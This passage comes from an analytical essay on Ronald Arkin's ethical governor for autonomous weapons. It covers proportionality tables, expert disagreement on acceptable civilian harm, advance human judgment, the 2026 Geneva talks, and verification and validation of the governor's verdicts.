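$$d(h) \le L(n), \quad \text{with } L(1)=0,\ L(2)=1,\ L(3)=L(4)=2,\ L(5)=3.$$

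Here $h$ is the expected harm, $d(h)$ is its category, $n$ is the necessity level and $L(n)$ is the worst category allowed at that level.

Raising a target from level 3 to 4 doesn't change the limit, but raising it from 4 to 5 removes the limit, since the table has no category above "high". The Protocol contains no exemption for very important targets. A strike on the enemy's best general would still be unlawful if the expected civilian deaths were excessive, and at level 5 the prototype could not refuse it on that ground.

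### The convoy and the taxi

Arkin's team demonstrated the procedure with the same drone that did not attack the funeral in the cemetery. This time it finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Military necessity is again 2, so only low collateral damage is allowed. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the drone's orders require it to engage enemy convoys.

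The estimator starts with the GBU-12, the more effective of the two weapons on board. It discards positions where the bomb would damage the hospital, because the hospital prohibition forbids them. It also rejects positions where the bomb would damage the apartment building. No prohibition protects that building, but the harm would be more than level 2 allows. It then finds a position that spares both buildings and keeps expected civilian casualties low, though the people in the taxi may die. Arkin's team explains that no release position could have eliminated the risk to civilians.

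The weapon table suggests why. If the bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it, and can kill civilians 2,000 feet away, then anyone within 1,000 feet of the convoy is in danger wherever the bomb lands. That would include people in a nearby apartment building as well as those in a nearby taxi. A building 700 feet from the impact would be outside the radius for damage to buildings but well inside the radius for harm to civilians. Arkin's team published no distances, so it is unclear whether the residents were far enough away or the program counted them as protected by the walls.

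Changing the necessity level has less predictable effects than the table of permitted damage suggests. At level 1, no collateral damage is allowed, so the estimator rejects the bomb and tries the Hellfire. The missile's 20-foot radius for civilians would probably not reach the taxi, so the robot would fire. It would hold fire only if the missile also endangered someone, or if the order to attack convoys did not cover targets of such low importance.

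At level 3, medium damage is allowed, but the drone does exactly what it did at level 2. The estimator still looks for the least harmful position for the bomb, and that is still the one near the taxi. The higher limit matters only if the convoy moves. Suppose it parks so close to the apartment building that every bomb position would damage it, and the program counts this as medium damage:

| Necessity level | Convoy in its original place | Convoy beside the apartment building |
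|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fires a Hellfire if that harms no civilians | Fires a Hellfire if that harms no civilians |
| 2 | Drops the bomb, endangering the taxi | Fires a Hellfire if the damage is at most low |
| 3 | Drops the bomb, endangering the taxi | Drops the bomb, damaging the apartment building |

In the right-hand column, the residents' safety depends on whether someone typed 2 or 3 before take-off. Arkin's team, which designed the system, described a level of 2 in these scenarios as "relatively low" in one passage and "moderate" in another, so two officers could easily give the same convoy different numbers.

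### Who decided that the taxi counts as low

Someone must sort the expected harm into categories before the table of permitted damage can be used. Arkin's team did this for the demonstration, and in a real system a lawyer or staff officer would have to. If "low" means one death, the table allows the bomb when the taxi driver is alone but forbids it when he has three passengers. If "low" means up to five deaths, the table allows the bomb in both cases. The team's account refers to a single potential fatality and also to the taxi's "occupants", so it is unclear how many people the program counted.

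People seem more willing to risk the lives of possible victims they know little about. In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments asking 2,204 participants whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few supported bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when they did not know who the bystander was. A designer choosing cut-offs months before a mission knows nothing about the people in the taxi, and might set the cut-offs higher than if he could see a family inside. Under the Protocol's presumption of civilian status, unidentified occupants should count fully as civilians.

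The estimator also evaluates one shot at a time. If the drone bombs ten convoys in a day and each bomb kills a taxi driver, every strike passes as "low" because the program doesn't add up the deaths. Several states declared when they joined the Protocol that they judge military advantage by the attack as a whole. A commander who takes that view should also add up the harm from the whole attack, which would require a running count that the printed procedure does not have.

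### The least harmful weapon

In the original scenario, the drone endangers the taxi at level 2 but would probably spare it at level 1. The Hellfire is available at both levels, but at level 2 the program does not evaluate it because the bomb has already met the limit. The procedure therefore minimises harm among the positions for one weapon, and moves to another weapon only when the first cannot meet the limit.

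Article 57 requires more. Suppose one bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying the convoy and two expected civilian deaths, while another has an 89 percent chance and no expected deaths. If two deaths count as low, the prototype would choose the first bomb at level 2. Almost any lawyer would choose the second. Arkin's team says that the procedure follows the principle of double intention, which the political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer argued that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the harm to them, even at some sacrifice to themselves. The prototype would not make even the small sacrifice of one percentage point of effectiveness to save two lives.

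A programmer could easily make the estimator test every weapon before choosing. But if it chose the one that caused the least harm, a drone with a chain gun would nearly always use the gun, which has a 2 percent chance of stopping the convoy. The program needs a rule for how much effectiveness to give up for each life spared.

Suppose the bomb would certainly kill two people in the taxi and the Hellfire would kill no civilians. Let $V$ be the value of destroying the convoy, measured in civilian lives. If people simply subtract the expected deaths from the expected benefit, the bomb is better than one Hellfire when

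$$0.9V - 2 > 0.2V, \quad \text{which means} \quad V > 2.9.$$

The drone carries four Hellfires. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of success, firing up to four gives a 59 percent chance, and the bomb is better only when $V$ is greater than about 6.5. If the convoy is worth five lives, the bomb is better than one missile but worse than four. The vehicles would probably scatter after the first explosion, though, which would make the later missiles less effective.

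This sum is not the legal test, because the law requires only feasible precautions and an attacker need not accept a large drop in effectiveness whenever it would save a life. Still, anyone comparing weapons that differ in effectiveness needs some idea of how many civilian deaths the target would justify. The prototype uses no such estimate because it always starts with the weapon most likely to work.

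### Easy and hard proportionality

Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm from a strike by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is to decide whether to strike at all. Sharkey imagines an attack near a school with 200 children, where good software reduces the expected deaths from 200 to 50. Someone still has to decide whether the target is worth the lives of 50 children.

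He believes that only a responsible human commander should make that decision, because it is qualitative and subjective. A strike might also harm the attacker's cause by turning the local population against it. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) repeats the distinction and quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher who works on military robots, who describes proportionality as "abstract, not easily quantified" and dependent on context.

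The distinction is useful but does not fit the prototype exactly. Sharkey writes that the idea of robots calculating proportionality better than humans concerns only the easy problem. But the prototype's program does answer the hard one, because it can refuse every strike on a target when the harm exceeds the limit. In the school example, it would refuse at level 4 if 50 deaths counted as high. The people who chose the necessity level and the damage categories would have made the judgment, and the program would apply it. The easy problem can also require judgment. If the weapon that would reduce the deaths to 50 were less likely to hit the target, choosing between the weapons would mean comparing lives with military advantage, which Sharkey assigns to the commander.

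Nallur (2020) concluded in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to assess whether a response is proportional. This is true of Arkin's prototype, which looks up the verdict in a table. But the paper was written before researchers began putting such questions to capable language models, and its conclusion does not show that looking up the answer is unacceptable. Human officers also work from tables and limits set by others, and a good table might prevent more deaths than an exhausted captain's attempt to weigh everything without one.

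### The reasonable commander

Arkin's defenders can point out that people have no formula for "excessive" either, and that the law does not require one. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same weight to military advantage and civilian harm, and suggested asking how a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them. Such a commander needs good grounds for the decision, given the information available at the time, but other reasonable commanders might have decided differently.

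This helps the governor's designers in one way, because they can choose a cautious answer from the reasonable ones, as they could with the hospital warning. A table that allowed no civilian deaths for a small convoy would be stricter than what many commanders would choose, but that would hardly make it unreasonable.

But the standard also covers how the commander reached the decision. A reasonable commander who saw a taxi beside the convoy might ask whether anyone was in it, or wait to see whether it drove off. She might also learn that the trucks were carrying prisoners and call off the strike. The prototype re-reads its sensors every cycle, so it would respond if the taxi left. It would detect the prisoners only if somebody had given it a way to do so, and the necessity level would stay at 2 unless a person changed it.

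The defence also depends on reasonable commanders roughly agreeing about what is excessive. If one commander thinks 20 deaths are excessive and another would accept 2,000, a standard that counts both as reasonable gives civilians very little protection.

### How far experts agree

In *Unreliable Protection* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested this assumption by surveying 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served for about 17 years on average, and more than 60 percent had combat experience.

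*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier Hebrew report on the same experiment, prints the scenarios. State B has unjustly invaded State A to annex part of its territory, and after two weeks of war both sides have suffered heavy losses. In one scenario, State A has a brief chance to bomb B's military headquarters, which would seriously damage B's ability to direct the war. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. Both targets are next to densely populated areas. The researchers told participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so the experiment tested only Sharkey's hard problem.

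Each participant considered both attacks, in random order. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could say that the attack was allowed only if it killed no civilians, that it was allowed at almost any cost in civilian lives, or that it was allowed up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. These are the numbers they named:

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
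|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

If planners expected the attack on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, more than half of the academics who named a number would allow it, but more than half of the officers would forbid it. A quarter of the academics would allow at least 500 deaths, and another quarter would allow no more than 50. The officers' mean limit was 11,448 deaths, which suggests that at least one of them named a figure close to a million.

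The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The researchers also varied irrelevant details, such as the order of the scenarios and whether the attack was in the past or the future. These had no clear effect on the officers' answers. The order seemed to affect the academics' answers, but the evidence was weak. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of terrorists and also found that experts' judgments responded to relevant facts.

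Nationality explained some of the disagreement. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues treated agreement as reasonable if the range covering the middle half of a group's answers was no wider than the group's median answer. No national group of academics or officers met this standard for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of range to median of 1.15 for the headquarters, while American officers had a ratio of 5.43 for the same target. The cut-off of 1 is somewhat arbitrary, and a slightly looser one would have let the non-American academics pass for the headquarters, but the American officers would have failed under any sensible cut-off.

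These numbers should be read with caution, because only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters. The scenarios also gave little detail about how much the attack would help State A, and included a warning that nobody could predict its exact effect on the war. One officer may have assumed that destroying the headquarters would end the war in a week, while another expected B to have a replacement running by the evening. They could have accepted different numbers of deaths even if they agreed on the moral principle. Commanders usually know more than this about a target, so they might agree more often.

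In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing piece as a coefficient. If $V$ is now the military value of a target in its own unit, the permitted number of civilian deaths would be $k \times V$. The researchers had hoped that experts could help them find $k$, but the experts couldn't. An engineer filling in Arkin's table would still have to choose $k$, perhaps without realising it. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the study, suggests two ways to narrow the disagreement. Planners could express the military advantage in lives saved wherever possible, and ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy made a similar attack. Both would make the choice of $k$ more explicit, and the second might make it more cautious.

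Another lawyer, Amichai Cohen, rejects the search for a number. He argues that the proportionality rule protects people mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate civilian deaths afterwards. He says that international courts have convicted very few people for disproportionate attacks, all in cases where the attackers had not taken every precaution, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because the number of deaths was excessive. If Cohen is right, disagreement about numbers matters less, and a machine that searched carefully for the least harmful weapon could provide much of the protection the law is meant to give, though the prototype would first need to compare all its weapons. But the duties Cohen describes would not protect the children at Sharkey's school if an attacker took every precaution and still expected 50 of them to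 die.

*Unreliable Protection* led to a philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality*, which draws conclusions from the experiment without repeating it. It argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character. Like McDowell's argument about rules, this approach makes a numerical table look unpromising. But officers of good character could also disagree about the headquarters, so the approach does not tell a commander how many deaths to accept.

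The experiment shows that engineers cannot carry out Arkin's project simply by asking experts for the right limits and encoding them. They could still encode cautious limits. Three-quarters of the officers who named a number for the headquarters, and at least as large a share of the academics, would have accepted 30 deaths, so a limit of 30 would rarely allow a strike that these experts thought excessive. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman consider a similar policy of not attacking in doubtful cases, but they warn that restraint can also lead to deaths if it lets an aggressor continue. They would accept the policy more readily in a war that does not threaten a state's existence.

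The results are as much a problem for critics who want to leave these decisions to human judgment. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist cites a warning by Cohen and the psychologist Paul Slovic that commanders may rely too much on gut instinct and emotion, which are open to strong biases. The participants in the experiment disagreed widely even though they could think in safety. If these officers were on duty on different nights, whether 100 civilians died in an attack on the headquarters could depend on which officer was on duty.

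A governor would at least treat the same attack the same way every night, but every drone using its table would also share its mistakes. The officer who apparently named a figure close to a million can affect only the attacks he orders, but if he filled in the table, the limit would be almost meaningless for the whole fleet.

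## Supplying human judgment before the mission

Arkin's best reply to the objection is to grant that the governor presupposes human judgment but argue that people can supply it before the robot sets off. A commander chooses the kill zones and the kinds of target, a lawyer fills in the table of permitted harm, and someone sets the certainty thresholds. The governor then only has to keep the robot within the limits these people have set.

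Many ordinary weapons also depend on people exercising judgment before firing. The crew of a long-range gun can't steer a shell after firing it, but people don't object that the shell lacks moral judgment, because the crew should have exercised it beforehand. If the same reasoning applies to the governor, critics have to show that people judged badly or too early, not just that the software can't judge.

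### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's team wrote the responsibility advisor to make sure that someone takes these decisions and answers for them. Arkin and colleagues describe five steps that an operator has to complete before a mission:

1. The operator enters their name, military ID number and date of latest training. A server checks these details and whether the operator may run the mission.
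2. The operator chooses from a library of missions that a commander has already approved. They can read each mission's history and rehearse it in simulation.
3. The program shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain text. The operator confirms each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws of war that applied.
4. The program does the same for prohibitions, but only for those that have changed since the operator's training.
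5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

In the full design, the explanations must also show why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot will decide who is a combatant and how it will keep its response proportionate. The operator must read what expert ethicists thought of similar missions. Like the operator, the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code must answer for their work.

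The advisor also handles overrides. Before forcing a shot that the governor has blocked, the operator must read why the shot appears to break each prohibition and tick each one off. Once two people have authorized the override, the system logs it and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues also recommend a final warning that makes the operator pull the trigger twice.

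Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. The advisor is partly an answer to him. If the robot bombs the wrong convoy, investigators can at least find out who accepted the order to attack convoys. But a typed name doesn't prove that the operator understood the order, and someone who confirms the same obligations every morning may soon stop reading them.

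In the team's test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried to start two missions. One was the funeral in the cemetery. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents who were planting a bomb, and the pilot was then ordered to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules both times, so the screens worked, but the test could not establish whether operators who use the advisor obey the law more often than those who don't. Arkin and colleagues left that question to later experiments.

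### Limits in place of supervision

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends exercising judgment in advance. He argues that users can have "meaningful human control", a phrase from the campaign for a ban, even over weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

Wood compares such a weapon to his office thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, and it runs the heating without him. He then imagines a smarter one that senses how warm he feels. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, even though a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood thinks he still controls it and is at fault for forgetting about his colleague. Likewise, a weapon need not understand the moral reasons of the person who launches it.

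The person needs a way to restrict what the weapon can do. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and engineers can program it to switch itself off after an hour. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. Either restriction would make the weapon much less likely to encounter a bulldozer, though it still couldn't distinguish one from a tank.

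Wood calls a machine that people use in this way "will-extending", in contrast to "will-offloading" systems, such as a program that recommends targets to an analyst who has stopped questioning it. The analyst approves every strike but may exercise less judgment than a commander who carefully plans one unsupervised attack. Operators could defer to the responsibility advisor in the same way, accepting a mission simply because the ethicists shown on the screen approved of a similar one.

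Groups such as Human Rights Watch want a person to control each attack. Wood objects that this would outlaw missile defences that armies have used for decades, because these often have to fire before anyone can react. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but a missile interceptor is a fairly easy case, since its targets are incoming weapons.

Wood's argument is more convincing about responsibility than about safety. In his view, even someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, though they use it criminally. A commander could therefore control a drone in Wood's sense and still be reckless to launch it. Wood recognises this and expects users to know the weapon's weaknesses, act in good faith and set narrow limits of time and place. He also rules out weapons that learn during a mission. If the drone kills a bulldozer driver, Wood can say who is responsible,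 but whether that person should have launched it depends on how well they could foresee what it would meet.

### Sparrow's concession

Sparrow thinks the governor rests on an "impoverished account of ethics", but he accepts in *Robots and Respect* that restricting the mission can remove much of the difficulty. For missions against submarines, aircraft or artillery, he says, the claim that robots will never reliably tell military targets from civilian ones "simply looks false", and robots might even do it better than people. If destroying anything military in the area would serve an important objective, the commander can also judge the military advantage before launch.

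Arkin's examples of narrow missions, such as clearing a building, are much harder cases. In "Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant" (2013), he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, but opposed a ban because the research might save civilian lives.

A small area makes the job easier only if the robot can tell apart the people and objects inside it. Clearing a building may take a few minutes and cover a few rooms, but the robot may find a family in one room and a wounded rifleman in the next. Sparrow doubts that robots can fight infantry in towns ethically in the foreseeable future.

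Some designers suggest that the robot could call a person whenever it meets a hard case. Sparrow answers that recognising a moral difficulty takes the same sort of judgment as resolving it. A robot that doesn't recognise a funeral in a field as a hard case will not call anyone. Simpler triggers are still possible, such as calling whenever more than three people are in view, but someone has to think of them beforehand. The robot also needs a radio link to make the call, and a submarine in hiding has to operate without one.

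Despite his concession, Sparrow wants a ban. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, and argues that respect depends partly on what people generally regard as respectful. Mutilating a corpse is wrong even though the dead man feels nothing, and Sparrow thinks most people see killing by robot as treating the enemy like vermin. He doesn't rely on the argument that robots make respect impossible because nobody decides that a particular man should die, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom she will kill either.

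This objection applies even if the robot never picks a wrong target, so planning would not answer it. But it depends on public attitudes, which may change, and Sparrow admits that this makes the case for a ban weaker than critics might like.

### A ship and a town

Suppose a commander sends a drone to sink an enemy warship in the open sea. It may attack only that class of ship, inside a marked area, and it shuts down after 30 minutes. Just before launch, reconnaissance finds no other vessel within 60 nautical miles of the area. If the nearest civilian vessel is at least a distance $D$ away and travels no faster than $v$, the area will stay clear for at least

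$$T = \frac{D}{v}.$$

A merchant ship traveling at 20 knots would take three hours to arrive, and the drone would have shut down two and a half hours before that. Provided the reconnaissance didn't miss a fishing boat, the commander's judgment that no civilian ship is in the way will therefore stay correct throughout the mission, without the drone having to recognize civilians.

Her judgment about the warship itself is less secure. The crew might surrender, or another attack might leave the ship sinking and unable to fight. Sparrow notes that a ship with its guns destroyed may look the same on radar as one that can still fire. A half-hour limit makes such a change less likely, especially if no other forces are attacking the ship.

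Suppose the commander sends a ground robot to patrol a town for a week, with orders to attack enemy fighters. The nearest civilians are already inside the area, so $D$ is zero and the formula provides no guarantee. During the week, families who had fled may come back for their belongings, and a local militia may agree to a ceasefire but keep its rifles. The robot's sensors might detect the families, but the robot could not take the ceasefire into account unless someone entered that information.

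How fast her judgment goes out of date depends on how often such things happen. Suppose that, once every two days on average, something happens that would change the commander's mind but that the robot can't detect. If these events are independent, the chance that none has happened after $t$ days is

$$e^{-t/2}.$$

This is 99 percent after half an hour, 61 percent after a day and 3 percent after a week. The rate is invented, and real events tend to cluster, but a week is a long time to rely on one briefing about a town.

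A judgment can also become outdated within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could have travelled 13 kilometres before the drones took off. The commander approved an attack on one formation, but the swarm would now be hunting single tanks, perhaps among farm buildings. According to the article, it is unclear whether the swarm should continue and whether the commander would be responsible if its attack then broke the law.

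Wood could reply that she should have approved an attack on every tank in a given area. Her decision would then cover the scattered tanks, but only if she had also considered the farm buildings.

The duty to call off an attack when the facts change makes long missions harder to justify. A gun crew cannot call off an attack for the minute or so that a shell is in the air, while a commander who launches a robot for a week without a radio link cannot do so for the whole week.

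She could divide the patrol into 168 one-hour missions and check the town before authorizing each one. Her judgments would be much more up to date, but this would require a working link and staff on duty day and night, so the robot would no longer be working unsupervised. The operator would also have to go through the responsibility advisor 168 times, and probably no one would still read the obligations carefully on the hundredth.

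Judgment in advance is therefore a good answer to the objection for the warship, and a poor one for the town.

### The American directive

US policy already allows people to supply this judgment in advance. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that anyone approve each shot. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague, because the right level depends on where and how an army uses the weapon. Under the directive, a weapon should also complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request further instructions. The warship mission would easily meet this requirement. The town patrol might technically meet it too, since a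 commander can intend a week, so whether the policy allows the patrol would depend largely on what counts as "appropriate".

The policy may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could put American troops and their allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

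The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems covered in the doctrine.

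### The Red Cross and the Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts limits set in advance, but considers them insufficient for some weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that target people. It would allow others only under restrictions on their targets, duration, area and scale of use, such as confining them to places without civilians. It also wants people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The warship mission would meet most of these conditions if the drone kept a radio link. The town patrol would be banned however carefully the commander planned it, because it targets people.

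At a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, states considered whether to negotiate such rules. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate effects, among others. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

Campaigners wanted a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. The groups also feared that armies would come to depend on these weapons before any rules existed. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations.

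The United States preferred non-binding rules. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report, lists the reasons given in an American paper of November 4. According to the paper, the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and nobody has shown that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate. It adds that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, whereas a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. The paper also argues, much as Arkin does, that autonomous functions can make attacks safer for civilians.

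The argument about civilians is plausible for a weapon that steers itself more accurately to a target someone has chosen, but it does little to justify the town patrol. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with the American proposal to spend five more years on the non-binding rules. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

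Russia's reasons are harder to establish. Citing Reuters, Moise (2026), in *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*, reports that Russia had not stated its position publicly before the conference, although it had opposed binding rules in the past. It delayed the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and diplomats told The Guardian that it deliberately dragged out the talks.

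Accounts of the European powers' positions conflict. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement. Moise says they supported negotiations without deciding beforehand whether the result should be binding. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries seeking a timetable for binding rules.

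The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. According to A News, a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to an Associated Press report on WFTV.

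The experts will also have to decide when a person must exercise judgment. RBC-Ukraine reports that at a meeting in September, the American and Russian delegations removed from a draft the requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. Without that check, a commander's last judgment could come at launch, and civilians would depend on whatever limits the instrument set on mission length and target choice.

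## Testing whether the governor's verdicts are right

If nobody has to check a target before the strike, the commander needs evidence before launch that the governor's verdicts will be right. A verdict can be wrong because the program does not follow its specification, the full set of constraints, thresholds and tables that people have given it. Even if the program follows the specification perfectly, a verdict can be wrong because the specification itself is wrong. Engineers call checking the program against its specification verification, and checking whether the specification is right for the job validation.

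In the cemetery demonstration, verification would show whether the program always blocks a shot near a listed landmark, but not whether the rules should also protect a funeral in an unmarked field.

### Proving that a program follows its rules

The prototype's constraints are fairly easy to verify. Its verdict on the funeral depended on four true-or-false statements, which can combine in only 16 ways, so a tester could try them all. Even 20 statements would have only about a million combinations.

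Events that unfold over time are harder to test because their order matters. Engineers can use model checking, in which software explores every sequence of events a program allows and looks for one that breaks a stated property. A model checker could have found the flaw in the exclusive-OR override, in which an operator's command to stop a shot can later enable the weapon. But someone would first have had to write down the property, for example that when the governor forbids a shot, the weapon is never live unless two people have authorized the shot.

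Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a kind of governor called a consequence engine. Winfield and other colleagues had built it for small wheeled robots. The engine simulates each action open to the robot and predicts what would happen to the robot and to people nearby. In their test, the robot was heading for a destination while people, played by other robots, walked towards a hole. The robot normally had to avoid bumping into people, but it could get in their way to stop them falling in. It saved a single person every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

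A model checker needs a finite number of situations, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine and replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. The engine first kept the actions that did least harm to people, then chose from these the ones that did least harm to the robot.

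The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a narrower property for each person:

$$\Box\big(\text{danger} \land \text{path} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\,\text{fallen}\big)$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The formula means that whenever the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never afterwards believe that they have fallen in. Moving one bracket would make the claim much weaker by limiting it to runs in which the person is in danger from start to finish, so people also have to check that the formula means what they intended.

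The first person never fell into the hole, but the second did 72 percent of the time. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, which left the hole between it and the second person. It then had no safe path, so the proven property did not apply and the falls did not contradict the proof.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, a person being in a collision, and the robot being in a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 cases and proved that the engine chose an action that would put a person in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

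These proofs took the simulator's predictions and the order of priorities as given. If someone had ranked robots above people, Dennis and colleagues could have proved just as rigorously that the engine sacrificed people to save the robot. They acknowledge that the engine cannot work out ethical priorities for itself, judge the same outcome differently in different contexts, or foresee that an action will leave it with only bad choices. It also cannot accept a minor harm to a person, such as coming too close, to prevent the robot's destruction.

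Later work moved to more realistic machines. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a 2016 system for unmanned aircraft that chose between plans when something unusual happened. Labels on each plan listed the collisions it would cause and the rules of the air it would break. Model checking showed that ETHAN only picked a plan that broke a principle if the alternatives were worse. In 2019 Paul Bremner, working with Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, published a controller for physical robots with a formally verified ethical layer that also logs its reasoning.

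The same methods could prove that Arkin's drone never fires near a landmark on its list. Such a proof would be useful because a coding error could kill people. But it would still hold if half the landmarks were missing from the list.

### Who marks the test

Testers can validate a governor by running it through many situations and comparing its verdicts with the correct ones, which a person has to supply. This is easy when a soldier has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. It is harder when soldiers are firing from a hospital and the staff have evacuated half the patients by the deadline. Experts disagree so widely about which attacks are disproportionate that whether the governor passes could depend on who supplies the answers.

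The people who wrote the constraints should not be the ones who judge whether the governor's verdicts are right. If a lawyer misreads a treaty, writes a constraint from that reading and then evaluates the governor, the lawyer will score verdicts that repeat the mistake as correct.

Examiners could also mark some cases as unclear and require the governor to hold fire in them. This would suit a governor whose rules are deliberately stricter than the law. The test would still need to count wrongful refusals, so that a governor could not pass by never permitting a shot.

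### What 300 clean trials would prove

Suppose testers give the governor 300 independent cases in which it ought to hold fire, and it holds fire in all of them. If $p$ is its true chance of wrongly permitting a shot in such a case, the chance of seeing no mistakes is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5 percent when

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx 0.01.$$

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most about 1 percent. Only cases where the right answer was to hold fire count towards this limit. If 200 of the 300 cases had been lawful shots, the limit would be about 3 percent.

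An error rate of 1 percent could still be disastrous. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 situations in which it should hold fire could make about 100 wrongful attacks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error. A simulator could run that many, but the examiners would have to supply the correct verdict for each one.

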